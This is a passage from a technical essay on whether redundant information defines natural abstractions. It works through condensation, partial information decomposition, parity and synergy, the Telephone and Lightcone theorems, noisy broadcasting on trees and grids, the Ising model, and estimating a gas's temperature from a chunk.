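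Physicists usually take the division as given. In *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology*, Fields (2012) quotes the physicist Wojciech Zurek's remark that it is "far from clear how one can define systems" given only the universe's Hilbert space and its *Hamiltonian*, the operator that determines how the state changes. Zurek later made "systems exist" an axiom.

In *Quantum Mereology* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), Carroll and Singh (2020) try to derive the division instead. They start from the Hilbert space, the Hamiltonian and an initial state, and look for a division into a system and its environment under which the system behaves almost classically. In a good division, the system becomes entangled with the environment only slowly and stays close to a definite path rather than spreading out. Part of their motivation is quantum gravity, where some researchers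 hope to derive space itself and so can't use it to define the parts.

This approach avoids circularity for the redundancy criterion because its test for a good division doesn't mention redundancy or assume any familiar objects. But separating one system from everything else is very different from dividing a gear into patches, and there is more than one possible test. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024), for example, looks for the parts in the system's energy levels. Two tests may produce different parts, and the choice between them is then another premise.

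Fields argues that a Hilbert space can be divided consistently only if its parts don't interact. This would be a problem for the redundancy criterion, because parts that never interact can't pass information to one another. They could share only the information they shared from the start.

### Information that only some chunks share

A third response keeps a fine partition but no longer requires every chunk to contain the information. We could divide the whole gearbox into small cubes. The cubes inside the gear would share a rotation speed while the cubes of air wouldn't, so comparing the cubes would help show where the gear is.

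Daniel C, who researches natural latents, suggests describing this with a *redundancy lattice*, a structure from partial information decomposition, which divides up the information that several variables give about another. Let α be a collection of groups of chunks. A latent is a redund over α if each group in α nearly determines it. Redundancy is strong if the groups in α are the individual chunks, and weak if they are all the groups that leave out one chunk. On the street of fences, the colour of a fence is a redund over the two houses next to it.

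Under this proposal, a latent is better if more groups determine it and if those groups are smaller. These aims can conflict, so there may be several latents that we can't improve in one respect without making them worse in the other. We could also build a hierarchy of concepts by adding each latent to the original chunks and looking for further latents that it helps to determine.

The number of possible collections grows very quickly with the number of chunks. Excluding collections in which one group contains another, there are 18 for three chunks, 166 for four, and 7,828,352 for six. The lattice is useful for stating which chunks share a piece of information, but nobody could search all of it for a system as large as a gearbox.

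### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* also allows different groups of chunks to share different information. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little as possible.

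A notebook tagged with two questions holds the information their answers share. For example, a textbook on differential equations might be relevant to questions about both fluids and animal populations. Copying the equations into both the fluids notebook and the animal populations notebook would waste space whenever somebody asked about both subjects.

In the mathematical version, the questions are *given variables* X₁, …, Xₙ, which play the part of chunks. Each notebook is a latent Y_A, where the tag A is the set of given variables to which it contributes. We must be able to reconstruct each Xᵢ from the latents whose tags include i. The cost of asking about a set B of given variables is

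score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents with broader tags),

where the sum runs over every tag A that overlaps B. The score can't be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the answers. If it equals H(X_B) for every B, the condensation is *perfect*.

Suppose two couples who don't know each other have tickets for the same train. Each ticket shows the departure time (three bits), a carriage (three bits) and a private booking code (six bits). Each couple shares a carriage, which the railway chose at random. In a perfect condensation, one latent contains the departure time and has all four tickets as its tag. Two more contain the carriages, each with one couple's tickets as its tag, and each booking code has its own latent. The alternative is to store a complete copy of each ticket:

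| Question | Condensation (bits) | Separate copies (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket | 12 | 12 |
| Both tickets of one couple | 18 | 24 |
| One ticket from each couple | 21 | 24 |
| All four tickets | 33 | 48 |

These four tickets have no exact natural latent. The departure time is the most that any one ticket reveals about all the others, but once we know it, each couple's tickets are still correlated because they show the same carriage. Condensation finds the departure time and both carriages without us deciding in advance who is travelling with whom.

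### How condensation relates to natural latents

We can find both kinds of natural latent inside a condensation. All the latents that contribute to more than one chunk together form a weak natural latent. In the example, this is the departure time and both carriages, which we can recover from any three of the tickets. If no latent is shared by only some of the chunks in a group, the latents shared by the whole group form a strong natural latent. For each couple, this is the departure time and their carriage.

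Conversely, we can use an approximate natural latent as the broadest latent of a condensation and give each chunk its own latent for the remaining details. The resulting errors are at most about twice the original ones.

Condensation also has a theorem about agreement. If two people make perfect condensations of the same given variables, then for each tag, the latents with that tag or a broader one, taken together, contain the same information in both condensations. The uniqueness of natural latents is a special case, in which the only shared latent contributes to every given variable.

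But the people still have to start from the same given variables. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoided calling them observations because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Demski prefers to think of them as questions that interest us. This is more candid than treating the partition as a fact about the world, but it makes the choice of variables depend on the observer's interests again. *Condensation and relevance*, Demski's follow-up from January 2026, describes both condensation and natural latents as ways to argue that if people agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, they will also share many abstract concepts.

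The problem of the die also arises in the follow-up. In a version of condensation where the notebooks contain actual strings of zeros and ones, recording a coin toss takes at least one bit, however biased the coin is. Knowing the bias therefore saves no space unless we combine several tosses into one given variable. Demski calls this an "unfortunate blemish" and suggests allowing symbols of different lengths, so that a likely result takes less than one bit.

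Perfect condensation is also demanding, because every chunk in a latent's tag must reveal that latent. Demski points out that some systems don't have even an approximately perfect condensation. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) requires only that any large enough group of chunks within the tag reveal the latent. This allows latents such as the biases of several dice, where each observation combines rolls of different dice and no single observation reveals much.

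With this looser standard, two people can agree on the given variables and still choose latents that don't match one to one. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, where a position moves up or down by one at each step. One person might record the position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on, while another divides the walk at different points. Neither set of records is more correct. But each position in one set can be guessed fairly reliably from a few positions in the other, so the two people can translate between their descriptions.

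## Parity and other information that no single part carries

Many staircases have one lamp and two switches, one at the bottom and one at the top. Flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on. Suppose the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. Someone who sees only one switch still thinks there is a 50% chance that the lamp is on, but someone who sees both knows whether it is.

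The lamp shows the *parity* of the switches, meaning whether the number that are up is odd or even. For two switches, this is the "exclusive or" of computer science, XOR. If P is the parity and X₁ and X₂ are the switches, then

I(X₁;P) = 0, I(X₂;P) = 0 and I(X₁,X₂;P) = 1 bit.

*Synergy* is information available from several chunks together but from none of them separately. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) give the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter alone reveals the message. If both contained the message in plain words, the message would be redundant rather than synergistic.

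A test for redundancy will miss synergy by design, so it matters how much useful information is synergistic.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

In most real cases, single parts carry some of the information, and some is available only from several parts together. For some pairs of genes in yeast, a cell survives if it loses either gene but dies if it loses both. If each gene independently has a 50% chance of being missing, checking one gives 0.31 bits of information about whether the cell survives, and checking both gives 0.81 bits.

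Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to sort such mixtures, called *partial information decomposition*. It divides the information that two sources give about a target Y into four amounts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

X₁ alone gives the redundant amount plus its own unique amount, and likewise for X₂. This makes three equations with four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information doesn't determine the four amounts. For the yeast, the synergy could range from 0.19 bits, if the two genes give no redundant information, to 0.50 bits, if all the information from one gene is redundant with the other's.

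Williams and Beer therefore added a measure of redundancy. For each outcome of the target, they take the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources give about it, then average over the outcomes. With this measure, the synergy for the yeast is 0.50 bits.

But the measure gives a strange result if the target is a list of the positions of both staircase switches. Each switch gives one bit about the list, whatever positions it records, so the measure counts one bit as redundant, although the switches are independent and each bit concerns a different switch.

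Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. Some of the properties researchers want are incompatible. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) showed that one decomposition for two sources can't be extended to more sources without making some of the amounts negative. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports a conflict even among three properties that each extend a standard feature of ordinary information theory.

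*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) points out that the amounts of synergy in a system can add up to more than its total entropy. On the staircase, the states of any two of the three parts (the two switches and the lamp) determine the state of the third, but neither does so alone. This gives one bit of synergy for each part, or three bits in a system with two bits of entropy.

The redundancy criterion avoids this dispute because it tests whether each chunk Xᵢ determines a particular latent Λ. The test uses the conditional entropy H(Λ|Xᵢ), whose definition is undisputed. For the two independent switches, only a constant latent satisfies the criterion exactly, so they have no redundant information.

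### Two systems that look identical

In *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, James and Crutchfield (2016) constructed two systems that show why a candidate latent is necessary. We can picture both with three houses around a triangular green.

In the "dyadic" system, there are three houses, and a fence, black or white at random, stands between each pair. Each owner sees the two fences beside their own house, so this is the street of fences bent into a ring. In the "triadic" system, all three owners see a flag on the green, which is red or blue at random. Each owner also has a lamp only they can see. The lamps are random, except that the number switched on is always even.

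| Measure (bits) | Fences (dyadic) | Flag and lamps (triadic) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of everything the owners see | 3 | 3 |
| Mutual information between two owners | 1 | 1 |
| The same, given what the third owner sees | 1 | 1 |
| Wyner common information | 3 | 3 |
| Gács–Körner common information | 0 | 1 |

The two systems have the same entropies and mutual informations, including the conditional ones, and therefore the same value for any measure that adds or subtracts them. Yet only the flag gives all three owners the same bit. Of the more than two dozen measures that James and Crutchfield tried, five distinguished the systems, including Gács–Körner common information and partial information decomposition. The decomposition did not distinguish them when it used Williams and Beer's original measure of redundancy.

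With three or more chunks, we can't test for redundancy using only the entropies of the chunks and their combinations. We have to add a candidate latent, such as the colour of the flag, and check it against each chunk.

The flag's colour is a redund but not a natural latent. Once we know the colour, any two of the lamps still determine the third, which leaves one bit of dependence unexplained.

### Parity as a candidate latent

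Suppose a corridor has one lamp and n switches, and flipping any switch turns the lamp on or off. The switches are independent, and each is equally likely to be up or down. Their parity, which determines whether the lamp is on, fails both conditions for a natural latent as badly as a single bit can.

Someone who has seen all the switches except one has no idea whether the lamp is on. The leftover entropy H(P|X₋ᵢ) is therefore one bit, so parity is not even weakly redundant.

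It also fails mediation. The switches were independent to begin with, so a constant is already an exact natural latent. But someone who knows that the lamp is on can work out the position of any switch from all the others:

I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ|P) = H(Xᵢ|P) − H(Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ,P) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Adding parity to the model creates dependence instead of explaining dependence that was already there. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025), a post on how a program might learn a hierarchy of abstractions, treats this as the general sign of synergy.

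Unlike parity, whether most of 1,001 switches are up can usually be determined from 1,000 of them. The answer is in doubt only if those 1,000 are split 500 to 500, which happens about 2.5% of the time. The remaining entropy is about 0.025 bits, compared with a full bit for parity.

Parity is an extreme case, but most functions are nearly as hard to predict from part of their input. Wentworth (2025), in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, imagines choosing a function from a million bits to one bit by tossing a coin for every possible input. If you know the function and all but 50 of the input bits, you typically have less than a thousandth of a trillionth of a bit of information about the output. A test for redundancy therefore rejects nearly everything one could calculate about a system, which helps explain how it could pick out a few concepts from an enormous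 number of possible ones.

### A string that survives resampling

Suppose we know in advance that a row of 100 coins has an even number of heads, and that every such arrangement is equally likely. Seeing one coin tells us nothing about any other, and even seeing 98 coins tells us nothing about either of the remaining two on its own.

But redrawing one coin at a time always restores each coin's original value, so it preserves the whole arrangement, which has 99 bits of entropy.

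Resampling every chunk once also returns an exact copy of the arrangement. By the definitions in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, this copy is an exact mediator, and it is weakly redundant because any 99 coins determine it. But a single coin leaves 98 of the 99 bits unknown, so strong redundancy fails almost completely.

Redrawing two neighbouring coins at a time removes the effect. The other 98 coins determine only whether the two match, so the redraw either leaves both unchanged or turns both over, with equal probability. After we redraw each of the 99 neighbouring pairs, all that remains of the original arrangement is that the number of heads is even, which we knew from the start.

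### A conserved quantity that is hard to read

A physical law could scramble the coins in the same way. Suppose the 100 coins start in a completely random arrangement. At each tick of a clock, the law picks a neighbouring pair at random and has a 50% chance of turning both coins over. This law is local, and it never changes the parity of the number of heads. After enough ticks, the parity is the only information about the starting arrangement left in the row, but any 99 of the coins give no information about the parity.

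Wentworth's 2025 post begins with a gas, where small uncertainties about the molecules grow until an observer can predict only conserved quantities, such as energy. Wentworth then suggests that natural concepts correspond to predictions that don't depend on many unknown details. A reader raised a similar example to the one above, objecting that the parity of a set of coins can be conserved even though it depends on every coin, and that it fails both the mediation and redundancy conditions.

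Another reader replied that parity seemed to be doing "exactly the same thing that made energy a natural latent". The first reader answered that knowing all but one of the molecules nearly determines the energy, whereas knowing all but one of the coins gives no information about the parity. The two never reached agreement.

I think—

though neither reader put it this way—that the disagreement comes from dividing the system differently. If the chunks are the whole row at the start and the whole row much later, either one determines the parity. Given the parity, the early row is no further help in predicting the late one, so parity is very nearly an exact natural latent. If the chunks are the individual coins at one moment, parity is the worst possible candidate. Energy does well under both divisions.

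Even over time, parity is useful only to an observer who reads every coin correctly. An observer with a one in 1,000 chance of misreading each of 1,001 coins gets the parity right only about 57% of the time, but correctly reports whether most of the coins are heads about 98% of the time.

### Whether missing synergy is a fault

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a trade-off in which redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy lets it hold more information but is easy to disrupt, since losing one part can be enough to destroy synergistic information. Two people who look at different parts of a system also can't both discover its parity. These are good reasons to leave synergy out if the aim is to explain why such people form the same concepts.

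However, people depend on synergy in many ways. The last digit of a bank card number depends on all the others, so a shop's website can detect a single mistyped digit. A company can also divide a secret among its directors using a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each director gets a different point on the line. Any two directors can draw the line and read off the secret. A single point is compatible with every possible secret. (The real method uses a finite set of numbers, so that one point doesn't make any secret more likely than another.)

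The redundancy criterion can still detect some of this structure. The card number is weakly redundant, because we can work out any one missing digit from the rest. If we group four directors into two pairs, each pair can recover the line, and the line is an exact natural latent over the pairs. The secret alone is not, because the pairs also have the line's slope in common. Synergistic information can therefore become redundant when we group small parts into larger chunks.

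*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* applies a similar idea to dogs. No single atom reveals that it belongs to a dog, but a skull or a strand of DNA is enough to identify one. The post proposes that each of these features is synergistic information about its own atoms, and that "dog" is redundant across the features. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) likewise treats emergence as a change to a coarser description, whose larger variables absorb the synergy between smaller ones.

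This account seems plausible for dogs, but we have to find the skull and the DNA before we can treat them as chunks. Also, if we add the parity of two independent bits as a third variable, we need three bits to describe a system that has only two, and the post doesn't settle how to avoid this overcounting.

Facts about relationships are often synergistic too. Looking at a key or a lock alone may not show whether the key fits, but once somebody opens the door, everyone nearby can see that it does. The staircase lamp lights the whole stairwell, so a person can tell the parity of the switches by looking at any patch of wall. Perhaps most relationships that people have words for have visible effects like these. If so, the criterion would miss fewer of these relationships than the examples suggest.

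### Emergence defined by synergy

Some researchers pose a more fundamental challenge by using synergy to define the important large-scale features of a system. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) call a feature *causally emergent* if it gives information about the system's future that no single part gives. They prove that a system has such features if and only if its parts have synergistic information about its future. As with redundancy, whether a system has such features depends on how we divide it into parts.

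They also prove that a feature is not emergent in this sense if we can calculate it exactly from one part. An exact redund is therefore never emergent, so the two criteria select different features.

The first example from Rosas and colleagues is a row of bits that is randomized at each step, except that its parity usually stays the same. No single bit helps to predict any later bit, but the row's parity predicts its later parity. They call this *causal decoupling*.

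For large systems, they use a simpler test. If V is the feature now, V′ is the same feature later, and Xⱼ is the present state of part j, then V is emergent whenever

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′) > 0.

If the parity has a 90% chance of staying the same, its current value gives 0.53 bits of information about its next value and the individual bits give none, so Ψ is 0.53. If ten parts instead all display the same bit, which is just as likely to persist, each part gives 0.53 bits of information about that bit's next value, so Ψ is 0.53 − 5.31, or about −4.8. A negative score doesn't generally rule out emergence, because the test subtracts redundant information once for every part that has it. But in this example any one part determines the feature, so the feature can't be emergent.

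Rosas and colleagues also tried the test on a simulated flock of ten birds, using the flock's centre as the feature. The score was positive only when the birds had a moderate tendency to avoid one another. With a strong tendency, they scattered and the centre became hard to predict. With little or none, the centre was predictable, but the information each bird gave about its future added up to more than the centre itself gave, because much of it was redundant. Most people would call the birds a flock whether they stayed tightly together or repeatedly split up and regrouped, so synergy alone doesn't seem to capture the ordinary concept either.

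Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten AI agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did. The agents needed both a common goal and different roles. But this is evidence about what makes a group effective. People who watch such a group from different places may still form only the concepts that each of them can learn from what they see.

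## Does redundancy follow from local physical laws?

Wentworth expects the physical world to contain redundant information mainly because physics is local. The argument has four steps:

1. Each part of a system interacts directly only with its neighbours.
2. Anything that passes between distant parts therefore crosses many layers, each of which is a Markov blanket between them.
3. A layer can't contain more information about the origin than the layer before it, so the amount falls from layer to layer and approaches a limit.
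4. Near the limit, each layer passes on almost everything it receives. Any information that travels a long way is therefore present in every layer it crosses.

*The Telephone Theorem* takes its name from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words rarely survive, but the length of the message often does, because each player roughly preserves it. In the post's physical example, a person measures the temperature of a toaster from the air some distance away, and the layers are shells of air around the toaster. The outer shells are cooler than the toaster, but the difference is predictable, so the person can correct for it. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as small draughts, destroy information.

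Let M₀ be the toaster's temperature and M₁, M₂, … the states of successive shells. Once we know the state of one shell, nothing closer to the toaster helps to predict the next, so

I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0.

The middle expression is how much someone could still learn about the toaster from the inner shell after measuring the outer one. For variables with finitely many values, *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states that this is zero exactly when P(M₀|mₙ) = P(M₀|mₙ₊₁) for all values mₙ and mₙ₊₁ that can occur together. The two shells then always give the same estimate of the toaster's temperature, so the estimate is an exact redund over them.

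Leon Lang found this mathematics "pretty tautological", since it amounts to observing that information cannot keep being lost forever. The observation is still useful at finite distances. If the toaster's temperature has ten bits of entropy, at most 1,000 shells can each lose 0.01 bits or more of information about it.

*Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* extends this to chunks that don't lie in layers. Suppose n chunks give information about some target Y, and we keep removing whichever chunk would lose us the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed H(Y), so at some point removing any one chunk loses at most H(Y)/n bits. The chunks left at that point are weakly redundant about Y, but this may only be because they contain no information about it. If Y is the parity of 100 independent switches, removing one switch loses the whole bit, so every later removal loses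 nothing.

### Resampling and distance

The summary in the Telephone Theorem depends on which layers we choose and which end we treat as the origin. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* aims for a single summary that works for every choice: all the information that survives when we repeatedly redraw one chunk given the others. We can calculate information that reaches far from each of many layers, so when we redraw a chunk in one layer, the other layers restore it. Resampling therefore conserves this information. Distant chunks should be independent once we condition on everything that resampling conserves. In the gear, once we know the rotation speed, knowing how one patch rattles does not help us predict how a distant patch rattles.

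The argument relies on the post's "Resampler Conserves Locality" theorem. The theorem implies that if each chunk interacts directly only with its neighbours, this remains true after conditioning on what resampling conserves. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review that Lang co-wrote, reports that Wentworth considers the proof sketch incorrect and thinks the theorem might be wrong.

The theorem can fail in a finite system. Suppose a necklace has 12 beads, each red, green or blue, and every arrangement in which no two adjacent beads match is equally likely. Going clockwise, a change from red to green, green to blue or blue to red is a forward step, and any other change is a backward step. If a bead's neighbours have different colours, redrawing the bead can't change it. If they have the same colour, one step beside the bead is forward and the other backward, and redrawing the bead either leaves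 the two steps alone or swaps them. The number of forward steps therefore never changes.

If we know only the colours of two opposite beads, seeing one half of the necklace doesn't help us predict the other. But if we also know that the necklace has six forward steps in total, finding three in one half means the other half must have three as well. Conditioning on a conserved total therefore makes beads that aren't neighbours dependent on each other. On a long necklace, this dependence is negligible for any two single beads, so the claim about distant chunks may still be a good approximation when the chunks are small.

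Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem (2023) is exact and applies to finite systems. It starts with a state X⁰ drawn from the joint distribution and resamples it for T steps, redrawing any set of non-adjacent chunks at each step. Given X⁰, chunks of the final state Xᵀ that are at least 2T apart are independent, because the effect of a random draw can spread by only one chunk per step. Within ten steps, for example, no single draw can affect two chunks 20 places apart, so those chunks can share only the influence of X⁰.

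However, X⁰ is as large as the system, so it is not much of a summary. One reader objected that the theorem only lets us discard information that could never have mattered. Wentworth replied that resampling erases much of X⁰, and that a useful summary would keep only what still helps to predict Xᵀ. The theorem doesn't show that this remainder is small. It also holds for a row of unrelated coins, so it doesn't show that distant chunks share any information.

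### What the theorems leave open

Information that reaches distant layers is redundant across the layers, but there may be no such information. Wentworth notes that the limit in the Telephone Theorem may be zero. In that case, as in a long chain of spins, the later layers lose almost no information only because almost none reaches them.

Information can also be present in every layer without being present in every chunk. Wentworth's example starts with a piece of string. Somebody cuts two new pieces to match it, throws the original away, and does the same with each new piece. After 20 generations there are about a million pieces. If every cut adds an independent error of about a millimetre, a typical piece differs from the original by about 4.5 millimetres, but their average length differs from it by only about one millimetre. The average stays about this accurate however many generations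 follow, because later errors are averaged over more and more pieces.

Each generation is a Markov blanket between the generations before and after it, so the original length is redundant across blankets. But a single piece gives a steadily worse estimate of that length. The averages of successive generations get closer to each other but never agree exactly. Wentworth calls this "The Big Loophole", because information can travel any distance even if no exact constraint ever holds.

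The theorem doesn't limit how much information survives either. If a line of computers copies a million-bit file without errors, the "summary" is the whole file. The 2022 post calls the claim that small summaries exist "basically proven", but concedes that it hasn't addressed their size. *Natural Abstractions* rejects this description because the claim is about size. Wentworth accepted the criticism and said he had been overexcited. He had assumed from experience with physics that exact constraints would leave only a few numbers to keep track of, which he now thought was arguably false in general.

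The review also objects to the use of infinite limits, and Wentworth agreed. A gear's rotation speed matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but noise would wipe out information about it long before that information could matter in another galaxy. Taken literally, the theorem's limit would exclude the gear's speed, even though the gear is the example that best illustrates the theory.

### Noisy copying down a tree

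Solved mathematical models help show when information does travel far. Suppose someone records a coin toss on a slip of paper, makes two copies and destroys the original. Other people then do the same with each copy, and so on, and each copy independently has probability q of being wrong. *Broadcasting in random recursive dags* (2023) credits Evans, Kenyon, Peres and Schulman with first asking, for general trees, whether someone who sees only a late generation can still work out the original value.

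Each copy has a correlation of 1 − 2q with the slip it came from. As in the chain of spins, these correlations multiply, so one slip in generation k has a correlation of only (1 − 2q)ᵏ with the original toss.

But generation k has 2ᵏ slips. If we score heads as +1 and tails as −1, and the toss was heads, their expected total score is 2ᵏ(1 − 2q)ᵏ. Even if the slips were independent, random variation in the total would be about √(2ᵏ). For the expected total to keep up with this variation as the generations pass, we need

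2(1 − 2q)² > 1,

or an error rate below about 14.6%. Early mistakes add further variation because many later slips inherit them, but below this error rate they don't make the total useless. The limit is known as the Kesten–Stigum threshold. For yes-or-no messages, Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids*, explain that no other way of reading the slips works beyond it.

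The correlations with the original toss, using the total score for a whole generation, are:

| Chance of a mistake | One slip, generation 20 | All slips, generation 20 | All slips, generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.00004 | 0.02 | 0.00000005 |

At an error rate of 10%, all the slips in a generation together still give a good indication of the toss, but a single slip is almost useless. With ten copies of each slip, the information could survive error rates up to about 34%, but with only one copy, any fixed error rate above zero would eventually destroy it.

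Messages with many possible values can survive more noise. *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026) notes that recovery is always possible when noise is below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, and sometimes possible above it. Suppose each copy is faithful with probability λ and otherwise shows a random value. With two possible values and two copies of each slip, λ must exceed about 0.71. With very many possible values, λ only has to exceed 0.5. Two random values then rarely match, so agreement between distant copies is strong evidence that both are right. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which the reader's accuracy approaches the same limit even if the final copies are hard to read.

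### From trees to grids

By generation 100, the tree has about 10³⁰ slips. Physical space doesn't have room for this growth, because the number of places within distance r grows only as r³. But neighbouring places can combine what they receive and correct some of the mistakes. In earlier work that Makur and colleagues describe, the layers of certain random networks needed to grow only as the logarithm of their depth, if each node took a majority vote of at least three noisy inputs.

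Regular grids preserve information less well. In the simplest one, layer k has k + 1 nodes, and each node away from the edges combines noisy bits from two nodes in the previous layer. Makur and colleagues proved that if all these nodes use AND, or all use XOR, the original bit disappears at any error rate above zero. In *Linear Programs with Polynomial Coefficients and Applications to 1D Cellular Automata*, Bresler, Guo and Polyanskiy (2022) proved the same for any rule that all these nodes share, if the error rate is close enough to zero or above about 10.5%. They left the range in between open because nobody had shown that more noise always makes recovery harder.

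Such a grid is equivalent to a row of cells that changes over time, with each layer showing the row at one moment. Storing information in a row is hard because noise creates islands of wrong values. A cell at the edge of a large island has wrong values on one side and correct values on the other, and a simple local rule can't distinguish between them.

On a two-dimensional grid, islands of wrong values have corners, which a local rule can wear away. In Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. If all the cells start with the same value, most keep it for an extremely long time despite occasional errors. *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (2025) proves that the critical error rate for this rule is at least one in 12,000, and the true rate may be much higher. Péter Gács also found a local rule that preserves information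 in a single row of cells, but *Squeezing codes* (2025) describes it as "extremely complicated".

With Toom's rule, every cell has the information from the start, so the rule preserves redundancy rather than creating it. Jiradilok and Mossel (2024), in *Gaussian Broadcast on Grids*, compare preserving redundancy with creating it in a model where each cell contains a number. At each step, a cell's new number is the average of several nearby numbers, each with fresh noise added.

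Suppose infinitely many cells all start with the same number. In a row or a flat sheet, no block of fixed size keeps a lasting trace of that number, although the whole row or sheet always does. In three dimensions, even a single cell keeps a trace.

The difference comes from how noise spreads. In d dimensions, the noise that entered one cell s steps ago has spread over roughly s^(d/2) cells, so each has about s^(−d/2) of it, which adds variance proportional to s^(−d). Each cell has received noise from about s^(d/2) cells in this way, so its total variance from that step is about s^(−d/2). The sum over all past steps grows without limit in one or two dimensions but stays finite in three.

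If only one cell starts with the number, averaging eventually loses it in any number of dimensions, and even reading every cell the information could have reached would not recover it. The number survives only if some cells amplify what they receive. In a growing row of cells where the original number and the noise have equal variance, the best possible correlation with the original is still 0.39 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 10,000. So information that vanishes in the infinite limit can still be available over any distance that matters in practice.

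### The two-dimensional Ising magnet

The Ising model can create redundant information even when no message is put into it. Suppose we arrange the spins in a square grid instead of a chain, and a mismatched pair of neighbours still has 2J more energy than an aligned one.

In a chain, reversing a stretch of aligned spins creates only two mismatched pairs, one at each end, which raises the energy by 4J however long the stretch is. In a grid, reversing a block of L by L spins creates 4L mismatched pairs and raises the energy by 8LJ, so heat rarely reverses a large block at low temperatures. At high temperatures, the number of possible shapes for a reversed region outweighs the increase in energy.

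The change happens at a critical temperature, where J/kT is about 0.44. At J/kT = 1, where a long chain has no shared direction, only about one spin in 2,800 on a large grid points against the majority. Observing any single spin then leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the majority's direction, so the direction is strongly redundant. At J/kT = 0.5, closer to the critical temperature, about 4.4% of the spins point against the majority. At J/kT = 0.4, above the critical temperature, there is no shared direction, and correlations shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every six places. The spins interact only with their neighbours at all these temperatures, so locality can't explain why some grids have a shared direction and others don't.

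A cold grid also takes time to settle into a single direction. If it cools suddenly, separate regions can point in opposite directions, and each spin then indicates only its own region's direction. Once one direction dominates, a very large grid can keep it almost indefinitely. Jiradilok and Mossel describe this as perhaps the simplest example of a noisy local system with a lasting memory.

It also matters whether the shared quantity can vary continuously. *Group Synchronization on Grids* (2017) analyses several problems, one of which we can picture as a grid of villages, each with its own compass. The villagers know only roughly how their compass differs from those of neighbouring villages, and want to compare it with one far away. If a compass can only be correct or reversed, they can do this in two or more dimensions when the noise is low enough. If a compass can be off by any angle, they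 can't do it on a two-dimensional grid, but could on a three-dimensional one.

*An Information-Percolation Bound for Spin Synchronization on General Graphs* (2018) models each link in a network as open at random, with a higher probability if the link is more informative. In any network, the information that two places can share is bounded by the probability that a path of open links connects them. If the links are so noisy that long paths almost never occur, distant places share almost no information, however the local comparisons are combined.

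### Redundancy as an extra premise

Redundancy doesn't follow from locality alone. *Natural Abstractions* lists locality, along with noise and chaos, among the reasons why most information in the universe is not redundant. Locality does seem to work against redundancy, because information has to cross many layers and noise can destroy it at any of them. Something other than locality must explain why some information survives.

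Branching supports redundancy in the tree of slips, provided the noise is low enough for the number of copies. Branching does something similar when an event leaves many physical records. In the Ising magnet, a stable phase supports redundancy because the surrounding spins push a reversed spin back into line, provided the magnet has had time to settle.

The redundancy in a gear also depends on a stable phase. In solid steel, each atom stays close to its place among its neighbours despite heat, so the patches of the gear have to turn together. A sudden blow to one tooth briefly makes them move at different speeds, until the vibrations have crossed the metal and died down. If the gear melted, its atoms would still obey the same local laws, but different patches of the liquid could swirl at different speeds. We therefore can't predict from the locality of the laws alone whether one patch's motion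 is enough to infer the motion of the rest.

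## Temperature, pressure and conserved quantities

If the gear melted, its patches would stop sharing a rotation speed, but once the liquid settled they would share a temperature. A shared temperature doesn't require a rigid structure, and the standard example of a system that suits the redundancy criterion is a gas in equilibrium. Wentworth and Lorell divide the gas into chunks much larger than an atom but much smaller than the container. They argue informally that any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and that chunks some distance apart are nearly independent given the temperature. We can check both claims with textbook physics.

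### Reading the temperature from a chunk

In a gas at temperature T, the average kinetic energy of an atom is (3/2)kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If we measured the speeds of all N atoms in a chunk and added up their kinetic energies to get a total K, we would estimate the temperature as 2K/(3Nk).

An atom can move in three independent directions, and the kinetic energy of its motion in each direction has an average of kT/2 and a variance of (kT)²/2. For N atoms, K therefore has an average of 3NkT/2 and a variance of 3N(kT)²/2. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives a relative error of √(2/(3N)).

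For helium at 20°C and atmospheric pressure, this gives:

| Chunk | Atoms | Relative error | Error in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few atoms | 10 | 26% | 76 |
| | 1,000 | 2.6% | 7.6 |
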